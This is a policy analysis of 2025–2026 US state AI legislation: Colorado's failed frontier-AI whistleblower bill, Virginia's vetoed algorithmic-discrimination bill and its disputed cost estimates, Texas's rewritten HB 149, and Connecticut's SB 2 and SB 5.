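On February 11, 2025, while the dispute over Senate Bill 24-205 was still unresolved, two Colorado legislators introduced House Bill 25-1212, which would have protected people at the largest AI developers who reported that a model endangered the public. The bill had nothing to do with hiring or lending, but it needed approval from the same legislature and governor, and many of the same lobbyists opposed it. It is therefore probably the closest thing to a direct test of whether the backlash against SB 24-205 spread to other AI regulation. The bill passed one committee but never got a vote in the full House.

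The bill's sponsors were Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, and Matt Soper, a Republican. Rutinel and Senator Lisa Cutter, who was due to carry the new bill in the Senate, had both sponsored Senate Bill 24-205 (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Soper had sponsored a law, backed by Governor Polis, that put $148 million into incentives and loan support for quantum computing, so opponents could not easily call him hostile to the technology industry.

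### What the bill protected

Suppose a Colorado engineer finds that her company's new AI model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus, and her manager releases it anyway. In early 2025, she might have had no illegal act to report. Existing Colorado law protects workers who raise concerns about workplace violations of health or safety rules, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Public Health Employee Whistleblower Rights* (2026), but a risky product is not a workplace violation. Nie (2025), in *Written Testimony of Michelle Nie In Support of House Bill 25-1212*, argued that whistleblower laws generally have this gap because their protections depend on the reported conduct being illegal, and AI develops faster than lawmakers can decide what should be illegal.

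The bill would have filled the gap by protecting reports of a breach of public-safety law, of a "substantial risk to public safety or security" even where the company had broken no law, and of false or misleading statements about such risks. The engineer would have needed reasonable cause for her belief, and could have reported it to the company, the attorney general, or another appropriate state or federal authority. The ban on retaliation would not have covered telling a newspaper, but a separate clause would have voided any contract that stopped workers from disclosing these risks. Nie told the committee that more than 500 former OpenAI employees had signed agreements not to disparage the company under threat of losing their equity.

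Companies would also have needed to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update the worker monthly until the matter was resolved. If the company fired the engineer, she could sue for her job back, attorney fees, and the greater of $10,000 or her lost pay. A court could add punitive damages if she showed by clear and convincing evidence that the company had acted with malice or reckless indifference to her rights. These terms come from the committee's amended text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Public Safety Protection from the Risks of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025).

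The original bill covered developers that had trained a single model at a computing cost of at least $100 million. The committee's version instead covered developers that, within the past five years, had both spent at least $20 million on computing for one model and spent at least $100 million on computing for all their models in some twelve-month period. Only the second version would have covered a company that trained four models in a year for $30 million each. It would also have continued to cover companies for several years after they stopped training large models. The sponsors expected the law to apply to around ten companies.

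The bill defined risk much more loosely than it defined a covered company. It covered any "substantial" risk that a model could cause or materially enable "death, bodily injury, or damage to property". The word "substantial" would have excluded trivial risks, but the bill did not define it. The bill also set no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage, whereas California's later frontier-safety law sets both.

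### The hearing

The House Judiciary Committee heard the bill on March 4, 2025. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, said that employees might be the only people who knew of a threat before a company released a model. The bill also had some support within the industry, including from the chief executive of an AI software company (*Written Testimony of Beth Rudden, CEO of Bast AI*).

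The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Competitive Council, the state's bankers' association and TechNet all testified against the bill, according to Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies*. So did Michael McReynolds of the Governor's Office of Information Technology, who spoke for both his office and the Polis administration. He said that the bill's broad definition of a foundation model could cover many harmless applications, that its right to sue allowed large awards, and that companies might move AI development out of Colorado in response. He warned that the bill "could deter investment in a sector that is vital to Colorado's economic future".

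The Sum & Substance's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado* (2025) reports another objection, about timing. TechNet and the Colorado Chamber, which had both taken part in the task force on Senate Bill 24-205, asked legislators to let that work finish before adding more rules for the industry.

The committee approved the bill 7–3. Soper was the only Republican in favor and Cecelia Espenoza the only Democrat against, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill* (2025). Espenoza asked whether the bill would undo the benefits of Colorado's designation as a federal quantum technology hub and make the state lose a major employer. Some other Democrats thought the bill was too narrow. Yara Zokaie, who voted for it, wanted the definition of risk to include financial harm and privacy violations. An amendment that clarified the definition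 and protected trade secrets passed only 5–4.

### Which objections came from the earlier fight

The request to wait for the task force is direct evidence of spillover. It was possible only because Colorado had passed Senate Bill 24-205, and the reason given for delaying the whistleblower bill was that the earlier law was still unfinished.

The argument was also weak on the merits. The task force had spent its time on matters such as "substantial factor", the duty of care and the right to appeal, none of which appeared in the whistleblower bill, House Bill 25-1212. The bill borrowed only its definition of artificial intelligence from the 2024 law, and that definition was not among the seven matters on which the task force had reported firm disagreement. The task force had also held its six scheduled meetings by January. In March, only bargaining over a bill to amend the 2024 law remained,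 with no guarantee of an agreement before the legislature adjourned in May. Waiting for an agreement would probably have delayed the whistleblower bill until 2026.

The objections to lawsuits and punitive damages cannot have come from the discrimination fight, because only the attorney general could enforce Senate Bill 24-205. Employers commonly resist giving workers a new right to sue, and the committee gave them another reason to object by removing a defense from the bill. The original text had barred punitive damages against a company that showed good-faith efforts to comply and to prevent retaliation. TechNet and the Chamber exaggerated when they warned of large lawsuits over lapses such as a missed monthly report. Punitive damages required a malicious or reckless employment practice, so a worker who merely did not receive an update could hope for $10,000 and her legal fees, a small sum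 for a company that spends $100 million a year on training.

Even without the fight over the discrimination law, opponents would also have complained about Colorado acting alone, since the state would have been the first to give AI workers such broad protection. The same complaint also came up in that fight. At the May hearing on the failed amendments to Senate Bill 24-205, the president of the Colorado Technology Association said that Colorado was still the only state with a law of that type and called this a threat to its competitiveness, according to The Colorado Sun. A legislator who had heard for a year that Colorado was dangerously ahead of other states on AI may have been more receptive to the same complaint about the whistleblower bill.

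The governor's warning about investment is the hardest to classify. Polis expressed concern about the 2024 law's effect on innovation when he signed it, and a year of complaints from technology companies may have strengthened that concern. However, McReynolds does not mention the discrimination law in either news report of the hearing. Polis also vetoed a bill on social media platforms in the same session, which suggests that he was reluctant to regulate technology companies in general. That reluctance would be enough to explain his opposition to the whistleblower bill.

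McReynolds's warning was weak. He cited a technology sector with 300,000 jobs and $125 billion in revenue, but the bill covered only around ten developers and would have placed little burden on them unless they punished workers for reporting dangers. He also ignored the spending thresholds when he raised the definition of a foundation model, and a worker at a covered company would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that the risk was substantial. The threat of relocation made slightly more sense here than in the fight over the discrimination law. A company that screens Colorado applicants has to follow Colorado's rules wherever its engineers work, but a developer could avoid claims from Colorado workers by hiring in another state.

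FastDemocracy's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the lobbyists registered on the bill. The opponents included the Colorado Technology Association, the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, Comcast and United Airlines, along with the groups that testified. Google, Amazon and Apple were only monitoring the bill. Supporters included the Secure AI Project and Encode, which campaign for AI safety laws, as well as the state AFL-CIO, the ACLU and a Teamsters local. Most of the named opponents were businesses and associations that do not train frontier models. Rutinel had told the committee that the bill would not affect banks.

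One explanation is that the coalition against Senate Bill 24-205 had begun to routinely oppose AI bills in Colorado. The Bankers Association, for example, was fighting both measures, and it went from monitoring the whistleblower bill to opposing it within ten days. But banks and airlines may equally have feared that if AI workers gained a new right to sue, their own staff would later gain it too. Trade associations may also have opposed the bill on behalf of technology companies that preferred to stay quiet. The register lists positions but not reasons, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

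### Why the bill never got a floor vote

After the committee vote, the bill needed a second reading, when the full House debates a bill and gives it preliminary approval. The House scheduled the reading for March 7 and then postponed it repeatedly. On May 5 the House postponed it to May 9, two days after the session was due to end, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Postponing a measure past the end of the session was a recognized way to kill it without a vote. The House did the same with the attempt to override Polis's social media veto, according to KOAA's *Colorado House of Representatives fails to override Polis' veto*.

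Cost does not explain why Colorado's bill failed, since the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimated that the bill needed no state spending. Lack of time is not a good explanation either, because the bill sat on the calendar for more than eight weeks.

*Health-care bills, data-center tax breaks die as they run out of time* (The Sum & Substance, 2025) gives the best account of why the bill died. It reports that the administration's warning about companies moving high-paying jobs elsewhere "seemed to erode support for the bill in the full House". No published head count shows how many members changed their minds, but the account fits the record. Sponsors who have the votes usually ask for a vote. Rutinel and Soper also had another reason to hesitate, because even if the bill had narrowly passed the House and the Senate had agreed,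 it would have gone to a governor who opposed it.

The bill died on May 5, the same day that Robert Rodriguez abandoned his amendments to Senate Bill 24-205. The dates coincided because May 5 was the last day for bills to pass second reading in the chamber where they started. The Sum & Substance lists several unrelated bills that also died that day, on subjects from hospital prices to greenhouse-gas reporting.

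The next night, a group of House members tried to attach a delay of Senate Bill 24-205 to a bill about how the attorney general manages consumer-protection claims. That bill needed preliminary approval before midnight. Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 law, talked through one amendment after another with Zokaie's help until 11:59, and the bill failed along with the delay. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) reports that the standoff almost ended the session a day early, with more than a dozen bills still waiting. The whistleblower bill was no longer among them, so the standoff cannot have kept it from getting a vote.

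The earlier negotiations over Senate Bill 24-205 could still have hurt the whistleblower bill by using up the time and goodwill of legislators interested in AI. The timing is consistent with this, but no sponsor, opponent or reporter gave it as the reason for the postponements. The discrimination fight gave opponents one extra argument and perhaps an existing coalition, and was probably a minor cause of the bill's failure. The governor's opposition looks more important, and he would probably have opposed the bill anyway.

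### No second attempt in 2026

The bill does not seem to have been reintroduced. The special session of August 2025 offered little opportunity to do so. The Colorado Chamber, the state's main business lobby, took positions on four AI bills in that session, and all four concerned Senate Bill 24-205 (*Tech Alliance Takes Positions on AI Legislation in 2025 Special Session*, 2025). *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by legislative staff for the 2026 regular session, describes no bill on frontier models or AI whistleblowers.

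Legislators were still willing to regulate AI. Besides replacing Senate Bill 24-205, they passed rules on chatbots for minors, health insurers' use of AI to review care, and AI in psychotherapy. They also passed a bill against using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages, but Polis vetoed it. They probably would not have passed so many AI bills if the discrimination fight had made them afraid of such bills in general.

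The complaint that Colorado was acting alone also no longer applied. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, lists whistleblower protections among the provisions of the frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut's 2026 law also protects employees of frontier developers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). A second Colorado bill would therefore have been easier to defend as ordinary, though perhaps also less urgent.

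Polis was still governor in 2026, and Rutinel was running for Congress. He faced Shannon Bird, the House sponsor of the bill that Titone had defeated by filibuster, in the Democratic primary. Groups with ties to the technology industry spent $5.5 million on television ads for Rutinel and against Bird, and Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026) linked their interest to his support for AI regulation.

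## Virginia's veto and Texas's rewritten bill

On March 24, 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, vetoed House Bill 2094, which would have made Virginia the second state with an algorithmic-discrimination law. Michelle Maldonado, the Democratic delegate who sponsored the bill, started from the same template as Colorado and reduced its requirements for companies. Opponents still predicted economic ruin, and some put a dollar figure on it, so the innovation argument can be checked against numbers in Virginia's case.

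### A milder version of Colorado's law

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, a law firm's comparison of the two measures, describes HB 2094 as the "business-friendly analog" to Colorado's 2024 law. Another firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025), calls its wording more "industry-friendly". These were the main differences:

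| Subject | Colorado's 2024 law | Virginia's HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| When software counts as a "substantial factor" | Its output assists the decision and can change it | Nobody gives its output meaningful consideration before the decision |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after a substantial change | Before first use and before a significant update |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Required | Not required |
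| On discovering discrimination | Tell the attorney general | No duty to report |
| Small deployers | Exempt from most of the paperwork | No exemption |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $20,000, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly | $1,000, or $10,000 if willful |
| Time to fix a violation | None guaranteed | 45 days, if the attorney general allows it |

The definition of "substantial factor" mattered most. Suppose the 200-person company from the earlier sections uses software that rejects every applicant who scores below 70. HB 2094 would have applied if nobody looked at the rejected résumés. If a manager read them and seriously considered each score, the company could have argued that the bill did not apply, whereas Colorado's law would have applied either way. The bill also covered only systems "specifically intended" for consequential decisions, which would have excluded most general-purpose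 chatbots.

HB 2094 exempted insurers whose regulator could examine them for discrimination, and it let companies carry out internal operations that a consumer could reasonably expect. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the think tank CSIS, counts 19 other kinds of excluded system, from video games to antivirus software.

Parts of the bill were stricter than Colorado's law. Impact assessments would have had to examine whether the system was valid and reliable, and deployers would have had to notify people of every consequential decision, including favorable ones. Courts would have had to read consumers' rights broadly and the exemptions narrowly. Some developers would also have had to label AI-generated images, audio and video. Opponents' best argument was that the bill had no exemption for small businesses.

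### The votes and the veto

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 almost entirely along party lines. The House passed the bill 51–47 on February 4, 2025. The Senate passed an amended version 21–19 on February 19, and the House accepted it 52–46 the next day, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025).

Maldonado told a Senate committee that she had worked on the bill for over a year with dozens of interested groups, and that each had won and lost something. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that the compromises won over Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia. They also lost her some natural allies. Consumer Reports opposed the bill unless legislators closed its loopholes and required developers to test for disparate impact. After the veto, EPIC wrote in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the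 bill's shortcomings would have made it "almost meaningless in practice".

Most business groups wanted a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Youngkin on the day of the Senate vote. It complained, as it had in Colorado, that nobody had first checked which harms existing law covered, and added that HB 2094 gave small businesses no relief. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, compared the bill to European regulation. ALEC Action (2025), a conservative advocacy group, recommended Utah's approach, in which the state relaxes some rules while startups test products.

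Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, warned that the bill could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town". In his Cardinal News opinion piece, *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), he told Youngkin to learn from Colorado, where the governor had doubted his own law and legislators were already considering weakening it. This is direct evidence that Colorado's trouble with its law influenced opposition to another state's discrimination bill. Renee Ding, who supported HB 2094 and manages a fund that supports Democratic candidates, also cited Colorado in a reply published by Cardinal News (2025), but she called it a "strong precedent" for balancing progress with safety.

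In his message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), Youngkin argued mainly that existing laws already covered discrimination, privacy and data use, that the bill's "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry, and that it would burden small firms without large compliance departments. He predicted fewer new jobs, less investment and less access to new technology, but gave no cost figure and did not mention Colorado.

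Youngkin's veto message fits the national Republican mood at least as well as a reaction to Colorado's law. He wrote that HB 2094 risked "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off". A month earlier in Paris, Vice President Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it’s taking off" (quoted in Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”*, 2025). Caroli attributes the veto to the national trend and to "the state’s Republican majority". The second explanation is wrong because Democrats controlled both chambers of the legislature and had just passed the bill.

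Youngkin could have sent the bill back with amendments (Andrews, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, 2025). An exemption like Colorado's would have answered much of his complaint about small firms, so his veto suggests that he objected to the whole approach. He did not object to every AI law, though, and on the same day he signed another bill by Maldonado, which extended the law on libel and slander to AI-generated content (Transparency Coalition, *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another*, 2025).

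Youngkin's complaint about small firms would not apply to a law that covers only the largest AI developers. His complaint about rigidity could, but Newsom had already made a similar one against Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, so opponents of frontier-safety bills had that argument before Virginia's veto.

Maldonado said she was disappointed and that the bill would have kept AI from discriminating in housing, health care and education. Days before the veto, she had told a radio program that she was ready to reintroduce the bill in 2026 because "we've already seen what happens when we don't stay up with technology", a reference to social media, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025).

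The House sustained the veto on April 2. An override required two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Maldonado had 52 votes in the House and would have needed 66 if the same 98 delegates had voted again.

Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026. The change of party made a second attempt more promising, though Polis had shown that a Democratic governor might also dislike this kind of law. California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier-safety laws and Virginia did not, but neither did most other states, so this is weak evidence that the veto discouraged Virginia's legislators from regulating AI.

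### Where the cost estimates came from

Kovacevich wrote that his organization's analysis found HB 2094 could cost "Virginia's AI stakeholders" $290 million, with further costs at each model update. CIO Dive dates that analysis to February 2025. After the veto, two National Law Review articles published on the same day gave a figure about a tenth as large. *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) reported that "industry analysts" expected AI developers to pay nearly $30 million. *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) stated the $30 million as fact, without attribution.

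Kovacevich did not explain the calculation, but the Chamber of Progress probably took 17% of the value of Virginia's AI sector. His article valued the sector at $1.71 billion, which gives $290.7 million. The percentage matches a European think tank's estimate that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to what companies spend on AI. Dean Ball used that estimate in Hyperdimensional in February 2025 to gauge the cost of the state bills. The smaller figure fits the same method if only a tenth of the sector's AI were high-risk, which would bring the cost to $29.1 million, or "nearly $30 million". A misplaced decimal point would give almost the same result.

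The match seems unlikely to be a coincidence. If the explanation is right, the Virginia estimate adds no evidence to the European one, because nobody had measured what HB 2094 would require a Virginia company to do.

The European estimate came from the Centre for European Policy Studies. Ball called it a ballpark figure and noted that the researchers expected costs of 5–15% in more normal cases. He also noted that the estimate predated ChatGPT, when most AI products had one narrow purpose, and he thought that general-purpose chatbots might raise the cost. That worry is reasonable for a law that covers any AI used in a decision, but less so for HB 2094, which covered only systems specifically intended for such decisions.

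A larger problem is that the AI Act requires far more than HB 2094 did. Caroli counts nine requirements in the Act for each high-risk system, on matters such as accuracy, cybersecurity and record-keeping, and ten more obligations for the company that provides it. Fines for breaking these rules run up to €15 million. HB 2094 did not regulate how companies built the systems. By Caroli's count, it gave developers two obligations and deployers three, and a company could meet most of them by following a recognized standard. Caroli concludes that it was "simply factually incorrect" to tell companies that the state bills imposed a burden similar to the Act's.

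Ball thought the American bills could be worse in some ways, because they made developers liable for negligence and because in Virginia anyone would be able to sue. But the version of HB 2094 that passed did not allow private lawsuits. Hunton's *Virginia Legislature Passes AI Bill* confirms that only the attorney general could have enforced it.

The probable calculation also starts from the wrong amount, the value of the AI sector. That value includes products that make no consequential decisions and would have cost nothing to bring into compliance. It leaves out banks, clinics, landlords and employers outside the sector that would have had to write impact assessments as deployers. The first error makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, and no published figures show which is larger.

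### What the estimates imply for one company

Neither Kovacevich nor the two articles said how many companies would share the cost. The average therefore depends almost entirely on a number that the reader has to guess:

| If this many companies had to comply | Average share of $30 million | Average share of $290 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300,000 | $2.9 million |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | $290,000 |
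| 10,000 | $3,000 | $29,000 |

A cost of $2.9 million could close a startup, while $3,000 would be a nuisance. If the $30 million covers only developers, as stated in the two articles, the number of companies is probably nearer the top of the table. There are many more deployers, since any firm that uses hiring software might be one.

The Virginia Institute for Public Policy, which opposed the bill, did estimate costs per company. In *VIPP Press Release HB2094 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it wrote that a small business could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year, and a large corporation more than $10 million. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the other estimates. At $10 million each, 29 large corporations alone would account for the entire $290 million, and three would account for the $30 million. The upper figure for small businesses is also hard to believe. If compliance cost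 17% of AI spending, the European maximum, a company would have to spend about $2.9 million a year on AI to reach $500,000 in compliance costs, and few small businesses spend close to that much.

For a company that uses very little AI, however, a percentage probably understates the cost. Suppose our 200-person company pays $6,000 a year for its résumé software. At 17%, compliance would cost $1,020, which would hardly cover a few hours of a lawyer's time, let alone a risk policy and an impact assessment. Much of this work takes about as long for a cheap product as for an expensive one. Caroli, who generally considered the bill light, had the same concern about deployers and asked readers to imagine a public school working through a technical standard of about fifty pages. Critics were right that HB 2094 would burden small organizations more, even though their totals do not show it.

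Only the state's enforcement cost has a published breakdown. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) estimated it at $425,475 a year, for two assistant attorneys general and one paralegal or investigator.

### Benefits and supporters' answers

These estimates count only costs. A fair comparison would also count the wages people earn in jobs that a biased system would have denied them, the loans banks make to creditworthy borrowers, and the lawsuits companies avoid by finding a problem early. If a wrongly rejected applicant loses $20,000 in pay on average, HB 2094 would have had to prevent 1,500 such rejections to offset a cost of $30 million, or 14,500 to offset $290 million. No one has shown whether it would have prevented that many.

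Ball considered the benefits and judged them modest. He cited a *Washington Post* survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by faulty facial recognition, and the police dropped the charges in all eight cases. Arrests are a poor test of HB 2094, though, because they were not among the nine kinds of decision it covered. His health care example is more relevant. Hospitals used a system that recommended less care for Black patients because it had learned from past spending, which was lower for them. Ball argued that testing often reveals such flaws and that existing civil-rights law can deal with the rest. But someone has to test for a flaw to find it, and HB 2094 would have given companies a reason to do so, even though it lacked the yearly check in Colorado's law.

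Ding replied to the industry more angrily, writing that its figures "border on fraud" and rested on "made-up evidence". She offered no estimate herself, and the charge goes too far if the Chamber of Progress took its percentage from a real study and used it badly. Her better point was that HB 2094 was narrow and that industry had helped to shape it. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported the bill, argued that companies would know exactly what they had to do because the bill named accepted standards. Its analyst Adam Cappio conceded that the bill might put too much of the work on deployers but thought their duties were reasonable in practice.

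For the prediction of a ghost town to come true, compliance costs would have to be high and companies would have to gain something by leaving. As in Colorado, moving offices would not have helped, because HB 2094 applied to developers that offered high-risk systems in Virginia and to deployers that made decisions there. A developer could have avoided the bill only by giving up its customers in Virginia.

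### Texas keeps a law but drops the duties

In Texas, Republican legislator Giovanni Capriglione introduced House Bill 1709, which followed Colorado's approach to high-risk systems and, as Ball noted, took much of its list of banned uses from the EU's AI Act. In March 2025, shortly before Youngkin's veto, Capriglione replaced it with House Bill 149. According to Pluribus News, the new bill dealt mainly with the state government's own use of AI, and it banned systems that discriminate by political viewpoint or incite crime. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

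The rewritten bill, HB 149, dropped the requirements that had made HB 1709 an algorithmic-discrimination law, namely that private companies take reasonable care to prevent biased results and write impact assessments. HB 149 forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it specifies that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Kim Miller of the policy-tracking firm MultiState, quoted by CIO Dive, pointed out that the bill does not require anyone "to actively ensure that AI is not producing discriminatory effects".

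An employer does not violate HB 149 if its résumé software marks down long career breaks and so unintentionally rejects more women than men, and not knowing about the disparity is a valid defense. Federal employment law still applies. Colorado's 2026 replacement law also dropped the duty to look for such patterns, but it kept rejected applicants' rights to notice, correction and human review, which HB 149 does not provide.

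It is less clear who persuaded Capriglione. Pluribus News reports that he changed his mind as venture capital and free-market groups were expanding a campaign against a patchwork of state AI laws and the Trump administration was warning about excessive regulation, but it does not name a group that asked him to drop particular duties. The national campaign is the most likely cause. His party's general opposition to such bills cannot fully explain the change, because he had belonged to the legislators' steering committee and had worked on HB 1709 with a conservative think tank. The Virginia veto cannot have caused it, because he had already abandoned the bill by then.

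Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology disagreed that anything important had changed. He told Pluribus News that nobody had expected Republican states such as Texas to pass strong AI regulation that year, and he blamed short legislative sessions and budget crises for the failure of bills elsewhere. Those constraints may explain the failures in some states, but they do not explain what happened in Virginia, where the legislature passed HB 2094, or in Texas, where Capriglione wrote a second bill.

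## Connecticut: two failures and a narrower law

Colorado's legislators modeled their 2024 law partly on Connecticut State Senator James Maroney's Senate Bill 2 (SB 2). That bill died in the Connecticut House in 2024, and a weaker version died there in 2025, both times because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney, threatened a veto. In 2026 Lamont signed Maroney's third attempt to regulate private companies' use of AI, Senate Bill 5 (SB 5). It protects some whistleblowers at frontier AI companies but does not require anyone to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

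### The veto threat of 2024

In 2023 Lamont signed an earlier AI bill by Maroney, which required the state government to disclose its own use of AI, according to CT Mirror. SB 2 was the first of Maroney's AI bills to put duties on private business. It would have required developers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination starting July 1, 2025, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024). A committee draft, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk" of unjustified different treatment or effects. Under that wording, a system could have counted as discriminatory before it harmed anyone. The 2025 bill covered only systems that produced unlawful results.

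The Senate passed SB 2 on April 24, 2024, by 24 votes to 12, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. Microsoft and IBM supported it, and Google had dropped its opposition and become neutral. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,000 mostly small and mid-sized companies, opposed it. John Kissel, a Republican senator, feared a "nanny state" that would question every business with 50 or more employees about its software.

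Two days before the Senate vote, Maroney offered a compromise, but it did not satisfy Lamont. House Speaker Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, had warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a House vote unless Maroney dealt with the administration's concerns about the bill's first seven sections. "We're stuck between him and the governor," Ritter said on the day of the Senate vote. He wanted the governor's office to say plainly that it would veto the bill. Lamont soon told reporters he would veto it, according to the Connecticut Business & Industry Association's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), and Ritter never called the vote.

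Lamont's office said AI was a fast-moving field and the state should not "stymie innovation". Newsday (2024) reports that Lamont also worried about making Connecticut an outlier among the states. The bill died on May 7, the day before the Colorado House passed Senate Bill 24-205, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. The innovation argument had persuaded a Democratic governor before any state had such a law, so Colorado's later problems cannot explain this first failure.

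### How SB 2 shrank in 2025

Maroney tried again with a bill that imposed the duty of reasonable care on developers, deployers and "integrators", companies that build someone else's high-risk AI system into their own products. An analysis by the legislature's Office of Legislative Research (OLR 2025) describes the version that reached the Senate in April. Deployers would have needed a risk program, impact assessments and a yearly check for discrimination. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to supply the documentation that deployers needed for their assessments. The bill was milder than Colorado's law in places. For example, developers would have had to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it had probably affected at least 1,000 consumers.

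Most of this disappeared on May 14. That morning Maroney announced that he had made the steps against discrimination voluntary. Companies that followed a recognized framework for responsible AI would get protection from punitive damages, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. Even that was too controversial, and before the Senate voted he removed the discrimination sections in an amendment that also took out the duties for general-purpose models and the labels for AI-generated content.

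The Senate then passed the bill 32–4 shortly before midnight. All 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans voted for it, according to CT Mirror (2025). Gary Winfield, a Democratic senator and member of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted yes but said the bill now had "a glaring hole in it". Maroney told Pluribus News he was disappointed that he had not built a bigger coalition for "the important parts of the bill".

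When AI was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, the remaining bill still entitled people to advance notice and, if the decision went against them, the main reasons for it. They could also correct wrong data and appeal a decision that relied on it, with human review where technically feasible. Colorado settled on a similar set of rights a year later.

Business groups still had concerns. CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) warned that employers might have to meet with "any consumer that disagrees with a decision". That was an exaggeration, because consumers could appeal only decisions based on incorrect personal data. CBIA had a better point about disclosure. The amendment had removed most of the exemptions, so nearly every business would have to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious.

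On the day of the Senate vote, Lamont said he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut "probably stricter and broader than most". The next day he called Maroney's changes constructive, but he later threatened a veto, and Ritter again declined to call the bill for a vote. Daniel O'Keefe, Lamont's chief innovation officer, said the bill would signal to companies that "you can't innovate here". He thought it was too early for a state with 1% of the US population to be among the first to regulate AI.

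The duty to prevent discrimination cannot have caused this second failure, because Maroney had already removed it. O'Keefe's argument applied just as well to a bill about notices, and would have applied to a frontier-safety bill. Once a governor's staff believe that a small state should not be among the first to regulate AI, cutting the most disputed sections may not be enough. Governor Polis and other leading Democrats in Colorado may have reinforced that belief by publicly asking for a delay nine days before the Connecticut vote. But the reasons Lamont and O'Keefe gave were much the same as those of 2024.

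Parts of Maroney's agenda passed in other bills. The budget made it a crime to share AI-generated intimate images without consent and put $500,000 into an online AI academy. A privacy law, Senate Bill 1295, let consumers opt out of the automated use of their data for important decisions and question the results. For housing decisions, they could also correct the data and have the decision reconsidered. Lamont was therefore willing to accept some rules on automated decisions in 2025, at least within a privacy law.

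### What SB 5 requires

For 2026, Maroney stopped trying to regulate high-risk AI in general and chose particular uses instead. His new bill, SB 5, passed the Senate 32–4 on April 21 and the House 131–17 on May 1, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026). Lamont signed it on May 27 as Public Act 26-15, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The table compares the act with the version of SB 2 that the Senate passed in 2025, which OLR (2025) describes in a second analysis.

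| Subject | SB 2, as the Senate passed it in 2025 | SB 5, as enacted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Jobs, education, credit, housing, legal and government services | Jobs only |
| When software is a "substantial factor" | Its output assists the decision and can change it | Its output meaningfully alters the outcome |
| Before the decision | Notice of the system and its purpose | The same, plus the product's name, the kinds and sources of data, and how the software will assess them |
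| After a rejection | Main reasons, correction of wrong data, and appeal | No equivalent duty |
| Duty to prevent discrimination; impact assessments | None | None |
| Chatbots | Tell consumers that they are dealing with AI | Similar notices for companion chatbots, plus suicide protocols and limits for minors |
| Mass layoffs | Tell the state whether AI or other technology played a part | The same |
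| Frontier models | No provision | Whistleblower protections |

Maroney had already added the layoff notice to SB 2 in the May 2025 amendment. SB 5 also brought back a duty to mark AI-generated images, audio and video, but only for publicly available systems with more than a million users a month. Starting in 2028, the act requires social media companies to get parental consent before showing minors algorithmic feeds.

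The chatbot rules apply to AI companions, which are chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user. From January 2027, operators must have a method for detecting when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, and must refer that person to help. They must also take steps to keep a companion from having romantic or sexual conversations with minors, or from pretending to be lonely when a minor wants to log off.

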